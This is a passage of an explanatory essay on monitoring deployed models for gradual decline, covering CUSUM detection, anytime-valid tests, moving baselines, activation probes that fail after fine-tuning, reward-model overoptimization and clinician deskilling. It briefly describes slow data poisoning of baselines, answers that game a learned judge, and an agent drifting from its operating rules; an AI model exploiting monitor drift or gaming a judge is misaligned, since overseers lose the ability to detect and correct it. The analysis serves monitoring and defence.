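A monitor can also detect a change in how often hollow answers occur without knowing which answers are hollow. Suppose a classifier flags 53% of hollow answers and 14% of the others. If the share of hollow answers falls from 32.0% to 19.2%, the share of flagged answers falls from 26.5% to 21.5%. With two samples of 2,000 answers, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. This works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same after compression, and checking that requires labels.

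### What would settle the matter

Supporters of label-free detection can reply that the contract example is a worst case. New laws and medical definitions usually have a publication date, so a company can get fresh labels then and rely on estimates at other times. A lender that does not use estimates may have to wait up to three years to detect a decline.

Accuracy estimates can also draw on outside knowledge. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's biases grow stronger when the data change, which makes its own outputs a poor guide to its accuracy. The paper combines those outputs with the outputs of a separate, more general model, and reports better estimates than earlier methods gave. However, the separate model would help with the new law only if it had information about that law.

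One argument for regular labelling is that many changes come unannounced. Fraudsters switch methods without warning, and a lender may never find out that its borrowers have less in savings. Li and colleagues recommend checking by hand or labelling more cases when estimated performance drops too low, when different confidence scores disagree, or when the estimated class frequencies change a lot. None of these signs would appear in the contract example, so the company also needs to check some answers on a fixed schedule.

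The case for labelling is stronger when an expert can provide a label within days, because 30 labels can reveal a large decline that no amount of unlabelled data would. When labels take months, an estimate from unlabelled data is better than nothing, but its user has to accept the assumption behind it.

An organisation could test whether a label-free method works for a particular use by recording the method's estimate of performance after every change of site, equipment or population, before any labels arrive. It would then label a random sample of the new cases and compare the estimate with the performance measured on that sample. The method passes if the difference is always smaller than the smallest decline that matters, and if the recorded changes include the kinds that the organisation expects.

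Showing that a detection method rarely fails would take more cases than most studies have. Even if a method had passed at all seven skin-lesion institutions, its failure rate at similar institutions could still be as high as 35%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 institutions with no failures.

The labels must also come from a fair sample. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which a laboratory result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, and shows that ignoring this selection can distort estimates of a model's performance. Suppose the hospitals confirm pneumonia with a CT scan only when the classifier gives a positive result. The scans would confirm 400 of 495 positive results (81%) in November and 1,680 of 1,759 (96%) in the outbreak. None of the 420 patients the classifier missed each day during the outbreak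 would have had a scan, so it would appear to have improved even though its error rate had risen from 2% to 5%.

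## How quickly can a decline be detected without too many false alarms?

Even when labels arrive promptly and come from a fair sample, a monitor can't detect a decline at once, because a few extra errors might be due to chance. Raising an alarm after every error would catch a decline quickly but would also cause constant false alarms in a normal month. Statisticians therefore fix the false alarm interval, the average time or number of cases between alarms when nothing is wrong, and ask how short the detection delay can be.

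### The cumulative sum

Early quality control in factories judged each measurement separately and raised an alarm if it fell outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this can take unacceptably long to detect a small change, because it ignores past measurements. In 1954, Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), has three steps:

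1. For each new case, compute the log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁/f₀). Here f₀ is the probability of the observation in normal times and f₁ its probability after the decline.
2. Add this to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

new total = max(0, old total + ln(f₁/f₀))

Suppose a radiologist labels 100 randomly chosen X-rays a day, and the hospitals want to know if the classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Each error adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, to a running total, and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.031, so one error outweighs about 29 correct answers. The table shows a short run in which the hospitals update the total once a day and the decline begins on day 4.

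| Day | Errors in 100 | Evidence that day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | −2.16 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.63 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.68 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 7 | +3.52 | 5.83 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.27 | 5.56 |
| 8 | 6 | +2.58 | 8.14 |

With a threshold of 6.91, the alarm sounds on day 8. No single day after the onset looks very unusual, since even a classifier with a 2% error rate sometimes makes six or seven errors in 100. Without the reset at zero, a long good period would push the total far below zero, and a later decline would have to raise it back to zero before it could start building towards the threshold.

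A threshold of h guarantees a false alarm interval of at least eʰ updates, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes. Here that is about 1,000 days. The mean delay in detecting a jump to 5% is about five days. A rule that raises an alarm after eight or more errors in a single day has a similar false alarm interval, but takes about eight days to detect the jump.

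### Lorden's limit

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, laid the basis for judging how good such a rule can be. He was a mathematician at Caltech, and much of his early work on the subject came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. For a long false alarm interval G, he showed that no method can have an average delay much shorter than:

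delay ≈ ln G / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of a case after the decline. For error rates of p₀ before and p₁ after, it is:

D = p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the limit intuitively. Each case after the change adds D units of evidence on average, and a false alarm interval of G requires accumulating ln G units before raising the alarm.

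The limit applies to the worst case, in which the decline begins when the earlier data are least helpful. For the CUSUM, that is when its running total is zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee call this measure somewhat pessimistic, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reports that Lai derived the same limit for a less pessimistic one. Lorden showed that the CUSUM reaches the limit as G grows, and Moustakides later proved that no method does better on Lorden's measure for any G.

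When the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, D is 0.0163. If the hospitals accept one false alarm per 100,000 labelled cases, the formula gives a detection delay of 11.5/0.0163, or about 700 labelled cases, which takes about a week at 100 labels a day.

This estimate is too pessimistic, because the formula is accurate only for very long false alarm intervals. The problem shows when the calculation is repeated in whole days. The same interval is 1,000 days, a day's labels carry 1.63 units of evidence, and the formula gives (ln 1,000)/1.63, or 4.2 days. The table compares the formula with the estimated delay of a CUSUM updated after every case and tuned to each new error rate. Both columns use a G of 100,000 labelled cases.

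| New error rate | D | Formula | CUSUM, estimated mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 19,500 cases | 5,300 cases |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 5,200 cases | 1,900 cases |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,450 cases | 690 cases |
| 5% | 0.0163 | 710 cases | 380 cases |
| 10% | 0.0843 | 140 cases | 90 cases |

Both columns show that detecting a small decline takes many cases. Lengthening the false alarm interval adds far fewer. Raising G from 100,000 cases to a million adds only ln 10/0.0163, or about 140 cases, to the delay for a jump to 5%. A hospital with too many false alarms can therefore remove most of them by accepting a day or two of extra delay, but detecting a half-point decline takes thousands of labels.

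Anthropic's routing error, which initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, was a small decline of this kind. If all of those requests had failed and the normal error rate had been 2%, a well-tuned CUSUM would have needed about 2,700 labelled answers to detect it.

Late labels add their own delay. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes 30 days later than these figures suggest.

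### When outputs look normal

D also gives an exact meaning to the phrase "the outputs look normal". *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that D is zero only if the observations have the same distribution before and after the onset. As D approaches zero, the delay in the formula grows without limit. When D is zero, the onset doesn't affect when the alarm sounds, so any alarm after the onset is a coincidence.

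D depends on what the monitor observes. If it only checks that answers are in a valid format, D is zero as long as the format stays valid, however many answers are wrong. In the pneumonia outbreak, the share of positive results rose from 4.95% to 17.59%, which gives a D of 0.105. With a false alarm interval of 10 million X-rays, or 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of about 150 X-rays, which the hospitals take in 22 minutes. If medical authorities change the definition of pneumonia instead, D is zero for the same monitor because the share of positive results stays the same.

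An algorithm can detect a change that is too small to see on a graph. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation, and an algorithm detects the change after about 500 observations.

At the other extreme, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates a D of about 3.5 per token for a signal of when a language model starts to make things up. For a monitor that sees the labels, where D is about 4.6, it puts the shortest possible delay at 1.0 token. These figures imply a false alarm about every 100 tokens, or every few sentences. The estimate of 3.5 treats the 33 numbers in the signal as independent, so it may count the same evidence more than once if several of them measure much the same thing.

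### Tests that allow continuous checking

The hospitals have to tune the CUSUM to a particular decline. If they tune it to an error rate of 5% and the rate rises only to 3%, the total still tends to fall, and the alarm depends on a chance cluster of errors. The mean delay is then roughly 3,000 cases instead of 1,900. The hospitals also need to know the normal error rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that needs neither. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for the average error rate so far exceeds the upper limit for the original rate by more than a tolerance. Zhang and colleagues built their prediction-powered monitor on this test and use the same alarm rule, but Podkopaev and Ramdas use only true labels.

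The lower limit has to remain valid however often the hospital checks it, and an ordinary confidence limit doesn't. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this on simulated yes-or-no data, using limits that should fail 10% of the time. An ordinary limit failed about that often when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly rose above 10%. A Bonferroni correction for every check prevents this, but it makes the limits much looser than necessary, because successive checks use mostly the same data.

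One of the better methods comes from gambling. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the classifier's errors, at odds that are fair if the error rate is 2%. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.969. As long as the error rate stays at 2%, the expected amount remains $1, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A hospital that raises an alarm at $20 can therefore check after every X-ray and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

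This guarantee is stronger than a false alarm interval, because most hospitals would never have a false alarm. But the gambler loses money while the error rate is normal. After 10,000 normal cases, the fortune is so small that if the error rate jumped to 5%, it would take about 7,600 more cases to reach $20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that goes back to Lorden. The hospital starts a new test after every case and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the false alarm interval is at least 1/δ cases. For the gambler's test, this method is the same as the CUSUM, because the best starting point is the last time the total was zero. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also turns the test for harmful shifts into a change detector, and finds that the detection delay is shorter when the model's average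 loss rises more.

The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although that change looks the mildest to a person. In a second test, a classifier gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and the tolerance was a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the right one. Of three levels of fog, only the densest consistently triggered an alarm.

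This approach is slower to respond to moderate declines. In one simulation, the original sample had 1,000 labelled cases, which left a margin of about 2.5 points on top of a tolerance of 5. A monitor with those settings would not flag the pneumonia classifier's 3-point decline.

Later work tries to shorten the delay or reduce the need for labels. Zhang and colleagues describe two approaches from 2025. Timans and colleagues test the current error rate instead of the average since the start. Schirmer and colleagues use no labels, but have to make assumptions about the errors of the model that replaces the labels. In their language-model test, Zhang and colleagues ran their monitor many times without any decline, and the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the permitted 15% throughout.

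### Gradual declines and moving baselines

The calculations so far assume that the error rate jumps suddenly. If it instead climbs steadily from 2% to 5% over 30 days, the daily CUSUM tends to fall until the rate passes 3.3%, on about day 13. The alarm comes after roughly three weeks instead of five days. At 10,000 X-rays a day, the classifier makes about 2,200 extra errors by then, compared with 1,500 for the sudden jump. That is only about 50% more, even though detection takes four times as long, because the error rate is close to normal for most of the early days.

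A gradual decline is more dangerous if the monitor compares each day with recent days. Many monitors update their baseline to allow for seasons, new equipment and other normal changes. If the error rate rises by r points a day and the baseline is the average of the previous L days, the gap between them settles at:

gap = r · (L + 1) / 2

Suppose the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.02 points a day, and the baseline covers 30 days.

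| Day | Error rate | Moving baseline | Gap to moving baseline | Gap to the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0% | 2.69% | 0.31 points | 1 point |
| 150 | 5.0% | 4.69% | 0.31 points | 3 points |
| 300 | 8.0% | 7.69% | 0.31 points | 6 points |

If a moving baseline keeps pace with a gradual decline, a monitor with a tolerance of one percentage point would never raise a justified alarm, even after the error rate had quadrupled. A moving baseline can also hide a sudden decline if labels are scarce. With 10 labels a day, a CUSUM takes about 38 days to detect a jump from 2% to 5%. By then, a 30-day baseline has also reached 5%.

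An attacker who can influence the data behind the baseline could exploit this through slow data poisoning, adding bad data so gradually that it is included in the baseline as normal at each update.

AI agents may decline gradually without any attacker. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) describes failures as the sum of many deviations, each too small to trigger a check. Over more than 200 consecutive sessions, an agent system followed 94% of its operating rules in the first 10 sessions and 61% in sessions 180 to 200. The average drop was less than 0.2 percentage points per session, so comparing one session with the next would show almost nothing. The figures need independent confirmation because they come from a single-author company paper that also promotes its own remedy.

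A fixed reference solves the problem of a moving baseline. Podkopaev and Ramdas always compare the current error rate with the original one, and their guarantee holds even if the data keep changing. In one simulation, they raised the share of one class from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 points, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise in errors. A hospital can also set an alarm for whenever accuracy falls below an absolute limit, such as 95%.

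A fixed reference can cause false alarms. If patients become harder to diagnose, the error rate rises even though the classifier is as good as before, and the alarm may never stop. If the reference describes the data instead of the errors, even harmless changes accumulate, as may have happened in Solozobov's loan study.

A mistake in the reference also persists for as long as the reference is used. Suppose the classifier made 20 errors (2%) on the 1,000 X-rays used to set the reference, but its true error rate was 2.9%, a difference that chance could explain. A CUSUM set for one false alarm per 100,000 cases would then give one about every 4,000 cases. The upper limit in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test protects against these extra false alarms but delays detection. Labelling more X-rays at the start reduces both the false alarms and the delay.

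A hospital can run two monitors, one with a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and one with a fixed reference to detect slow ones. It should replace the fixed reference only after checking with fresh labels that the classifier still works well. Without that check, a reference replaced every year would just be a moving baseline that updates more slowly.

### A claim of detection 4.4 times sooner

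Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that needs no labels and, they report, detects disturbances 4.4 times sooner than the usual measure of success. Their measure, bi-predictability, describes how closely a system's observations S, actions A and next observations S′ are linked:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. If a robot's actions stop having their usual effects, P should change, perhaps before the robot fails at its task.

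The researchers tested this on a simulated two-legged running robot. They disturbed it in eight ways, such as adding noise to its sensors or increasing gravity by 10%. They computed P and three related measures over windows of 300 time steps, with a new window every 50 steps. A disturbance counted as detected when any of the four measures moved more than three standard deviations from its normal average. Together, the four measures detected 89% of disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. The reward, which is the score the robot was trained to maximise, detected 44%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

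The comparison favours the new method, because it had four chances to raise an alarm at each window and the reward had one. P alone took 74 windows, 2.5 times faster than the reward. The researchers also don't report how often each method gives a false alarm, so the delays are hard to compare. After the disturbance began, each run continued for 36,000 steps, or 120 non-overlapping windows. If a measure is normally distributed and nothing is wrong, it has about a 28% chance of crossing the three-standard-deviation line in at least one of those windows. For four independent measures, the chance that at least one crosses would be 73%. The four here are related, so the true figure is probably in between, and some reported detections may be coincidences.

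Other reasons for caution are that the disturbances were abrupt and the test used only one simulated task. The researchers say they excluded five of the 21 trained agents from the detection analysis because their normal rewards were too unstable, but the reported 168 trials match all 21 agents tested on eight disturbances each. A fairer test would set both methods to the same interval between false alarms and apply a CUSUM to the reward as well.

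Hafez and colleagues also tried the measure on conversations between language models. It detected every sudden contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark they inserted. P correlated significantly with the similarity of the texts in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's quality scores in only 15. P might therefore not change if a model starts giving answers that are fluent and relevant but wrong.

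## Do the monitors and the people watching decline too?

A well-chosen threshold is little help if the monitor has got worse. Each of the four views depends on something that has to stay reliable, such as an error estimator, a second observer or a set of test answers. A monitor that has become less sensitive gives fewer alarms, which looks like good news. The monitor can therefore have its own hollow period, and if the main system starts to decline during that time, the decline will probably last longer.

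### Monitors that read a model's internal numbers

Some developers monitor a language model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. A probe might check whether a request is harmful or contains personal data. Its score is usually a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that the developers set when they train the probe.

Developers often update the model without updating the probe. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, (2, 0) for harmful requests and (−2, 0) for harmless ones. A probe that reads the first number separates them perfectly. If further training rotates this pattern by 90 degrees, harmful requests produce (0, 2) and harmless ones (0, −2). The model still distinguishes the two kinds of request as clearly as before, but the probe now scores every request 0.

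Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often something like this happens in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes at six depths in each model for four tasks: recognising harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and ran the old probes on the new versions.

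Five of the updates compressed the model. The other seven fine-tuned it, or trained it further on new examples, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Three of these kept the added weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one (QLoRA) trained them on top of a compressed model. The table gives the change in the probes' AUROC, which measures how well they rank cases.

| Update | Combinations tested | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
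|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Compression did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning made about one in seven unusable by Duan's standard (an AUROC below 0.70). The probes for personal data declined most. Across all updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05 in AUROC, compared with 8% of the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The personal-data probes also started from a lower AUROC (a median of 0.85, compared with 0.99), and two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically changed how the model handled personal data.

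The number of combinations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mostly the same probes failed whether the added weights were separate or merged, and results from two small models can't show what happens in larger ones.

Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using facts such as the type of update, the task and the probe's original accuracy. For types of update missing from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for simple averages of past results. For a model missing from the training data, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.67 compared with 0.64, so a developer with a new model would gain little by using the predictions instead of the averages.

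Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. In the two-number example, rotating the pattern back would make the old probe work again. Duan similarly ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and found the conversion that best turned the new model's internal numbers into the old model's. This method repaired all 111 of the 216 combinations that needed repair.

A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC, which is a low standard. For example, a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. Typical results were better, and the probes for personal data and harmful requests returned almost exactly to their original levels. The method needs no labels, but a developer needs them to check whether it worked.

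### Judges that developers train against

A monitor can also become less accurate when the answers it judges change, even if the monitor and the model's internal numbers stay the same. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a learned judge that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training favours the answers the judge scores highly. Some of these are better, but others score highly because of the judge's mistakes, such as giving too much credit for length.

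Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. As they selected or trained answers to please a smaller judge, true quality rose at first and then fell, although the judge's score kept rising. In one method, the language model writes n answers and the judge picks the best. They described the gain in true quality from this method with the formula:

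gain = d · (α − β · d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the judge. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 |

A developer who saw only the judge's score would have no reason to stop at 150 answers. To find the peak, the developer needs ratings from a source that played no part in the selection, such as people rating a random sample of the chosen answers. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because its standard of true quality was another model.

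### Tired people who feel alert

A radiologist who labels X-rays and a driver who supervises a car's driving system are also monitors. Sleep research suggests that they can get worse at the job without noticing.

In one laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assigned healthy adults to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed each night for 14 days. In the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, performance on mental tasks got steadily worse until it was as poor as after one or two nights without sleep. Participants in both groups felt sleepier at the start, but their sleepiness ratings then almost levelled off. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the 4-hour group performed worse.

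Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps 6 hours a night is awake for 18, which is 2.2 hours past that point each day, or about 30 hours over two weeks. Someone who sleeps 4 hours accumulates about 58 and should have nearly twice as many extra lapses, but may feel no sleepier than the person who sleeps 6.

The volunteers were between 21 and 38 years old, and laboratory tasks are simpler than reading X-rays. How sleepy people feel also doesn't always level off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* compares several such experiments and cites one by Lo and colleagues in which the effects built up strongly from the second night. Still, a hospital should not rely on radiologists to report when they are too tired to work well, for much the same reason that it should not rely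 on a classifier's confidence alone.

### Endoscopists who work with AI

People may also lose a skill because software does part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so health services use the rate to measure quality.

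*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to find growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared roughly three months before the change with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived.

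| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

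Individual endoscopists could hardly have noticed the drop. Each did an average of 34 examinations without AI in the second period. In that many examinations, an endoscopist would find adenomas in about ten patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### Other explanations for the drop

The centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors with less time or more fatigue. He also doubts that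 such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

Chance may also have played a part. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the AI arrived had the largest drops, of 8.4 and 12.1 points. If those early rates were unusually high by chance, they would probably have fallen even without the AI.

The adenoma detection rate with AI lay between the other two rates. This would happen if a heavier workload made everyone miss more adenomas and the AI made up for some of the loss, but it would also happen if the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI. A comparison with Polish centres that had the same increase in workload but no AI would help to separate these explanations.

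It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). The endoscopists found six cancers before the change and eight after it without AI, but these numbers are too small to show much.

#### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including adenomas.)

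| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. The experienced group could still have declined, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide a decline.

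Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The results may also differ because the two studies counted different things. If endoscopists who are used to AI mainly miss very small adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate would not. This would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

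A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues makes the first explanation less convincing. Its endoscopists also did some examinations with AI and some without during the same period. Their detection rate without AI did not fall over three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

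The evidence that AI makes endoscopists worse is therefore weak so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues. They described it as "hypothesis-generating" when they replied to letters about it, and called for rigorous trials.

#### A detection rate that may lose its meaning

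The Japanese data also cast some doubt on using the detection rate as a monitor. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. However, the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed from the others in ways that the matching did not remove.

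This resembles the problem with learned judges. The detection rate probably used to be a good guide because a doctor who found many adenomas had inspected the bowel carefully. If software raises the rate by marking tiny adenomas, a higher rate no longer shows that the doctor was careful. The letter adds that this could make it possible to game the measure.

### What people still notice

People also find declines that automated checks miss. They found most of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant, for instance, and Anthropic's users complained about Claude before the company's tests showed a problem. These people needed the output and knew roughly what to expect, so they could notice faults that nobody had written a check for.

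They could notice a problem much more easily than the Polish endoscopists could. A forgetful programming assistant or a missing digest is visible in a single case, but a rise in an error rate from 2% to 5% is visible only across many cases, because each new error looks like the errors that always occurred. A hospital therefore needs people who look for strange failures, and statistics that detect small changes in the rate of ordinary ones.

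AI could still make people worse at noticing strange failures. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people learn to judge a task by doing it, and lose this ability when AI does the task for them. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing a missing clause. The article gives no direct measurement of this loss. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated aid missed a problem or gave a wrong prompt, even though they had the information to catch the mistake. These errors are evidence that the pilots trusted automation too much, which can happen without any loss of skill.

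van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, also distinguish excessive trust from a gradual change in what people practise. They think the second can be harmless. An endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting growths might spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The danger arises when the AI fails and nobody has kept up the skill to work without it.

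### Rechecks, unaided practice and false declines

The simplest precaution is to recheck a monitor after every change to the system it watches. Duan recommends doing this by default after fine-tuning, with occasional checks after compression. It need not be expensive. Across all the updates, the typical personal-data probe found 14 percentage points fewer of the real cases, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a probe used to find 80% of cases, the formula for sample sizes in the fourth view gives:

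n ≈ 7.8 · 0.8 · 0.2 / 0.14² ≈ 64

With 64 known cases of personal data, a developer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. The test also needs some cases without personal data, since an update could make the probe flag everything.

For people, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The World Economic Forum article compares the practice to the regular flying that pilots must do without autopilot. But the Polish endoscopists already did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period. If the AI did cause their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The separate records were more clearly useful, because a centre that used AI for every examination could not have measured how well its doctors worked without it.

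Known cases can test people too. Airports, for example, test baggage screeners by inserting false weapons into X-ray images. A hospital can test its whole alarm procedure with a simulated decline. It could change 3% of the classifier's answers from right to wrong in a copy of its records, starting on a chosen day. The error rate would rise from 2% to about 5%, which the daily CUSUM should detect after about five days on average. If no alarm has sounded after three weeks, the software may be at fault. If an alarm sounds and nobody responds, the problem lies with the staff. The test covers only the kind of decline that the hospital chose to simulate.

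### Where the checking can stop

These tests can also fail without anyone noticing. Staff may stop running them, or the known cases may go out of date. The hospital could check the tests too, and then check those checks, but each extra layer would usually add less than the one before.

Suppose a monitor breaks once every two years on average, and a monthly test always finds the fault. The monitor is then broken for about half a month every two years, or 2% of the time. If the monthly tests also lapse once every ten years, and a yearly review always restarts them, the monitor is broken about 3% of the time. A further check on the yearly review would help only if the review also lapsed.

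This calculation assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If a budget cut ends both the monthly tests and the yearly review, the monitor could stay broken for years. An update could also make both a probe and the model that checks it unreliable.

Monitors can also check one another. Software can test people with known cases, while people read the software's output and investigate anything odd. As with the sensors in a self-driving car, these checks can identify a faulty part only while enough of the others work. They can also miss a mistake that all the monitors share, such as an outdated definition of pneumonia.

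The monitors therefore ultimately have to be checked against a fact that does not depend on any of them. For colonoscopy, that fact is whether patients develop bowel cancer in the years after an examination that found none. The adenoma detection rate is a faster substitute, but only later cancers can show whether it is still a good one when doctors use AI. These cancers are too rare and appear too late for routine monitoring, but a hospital can use them every few years to check whether its faster measures still predict what happens to patients.
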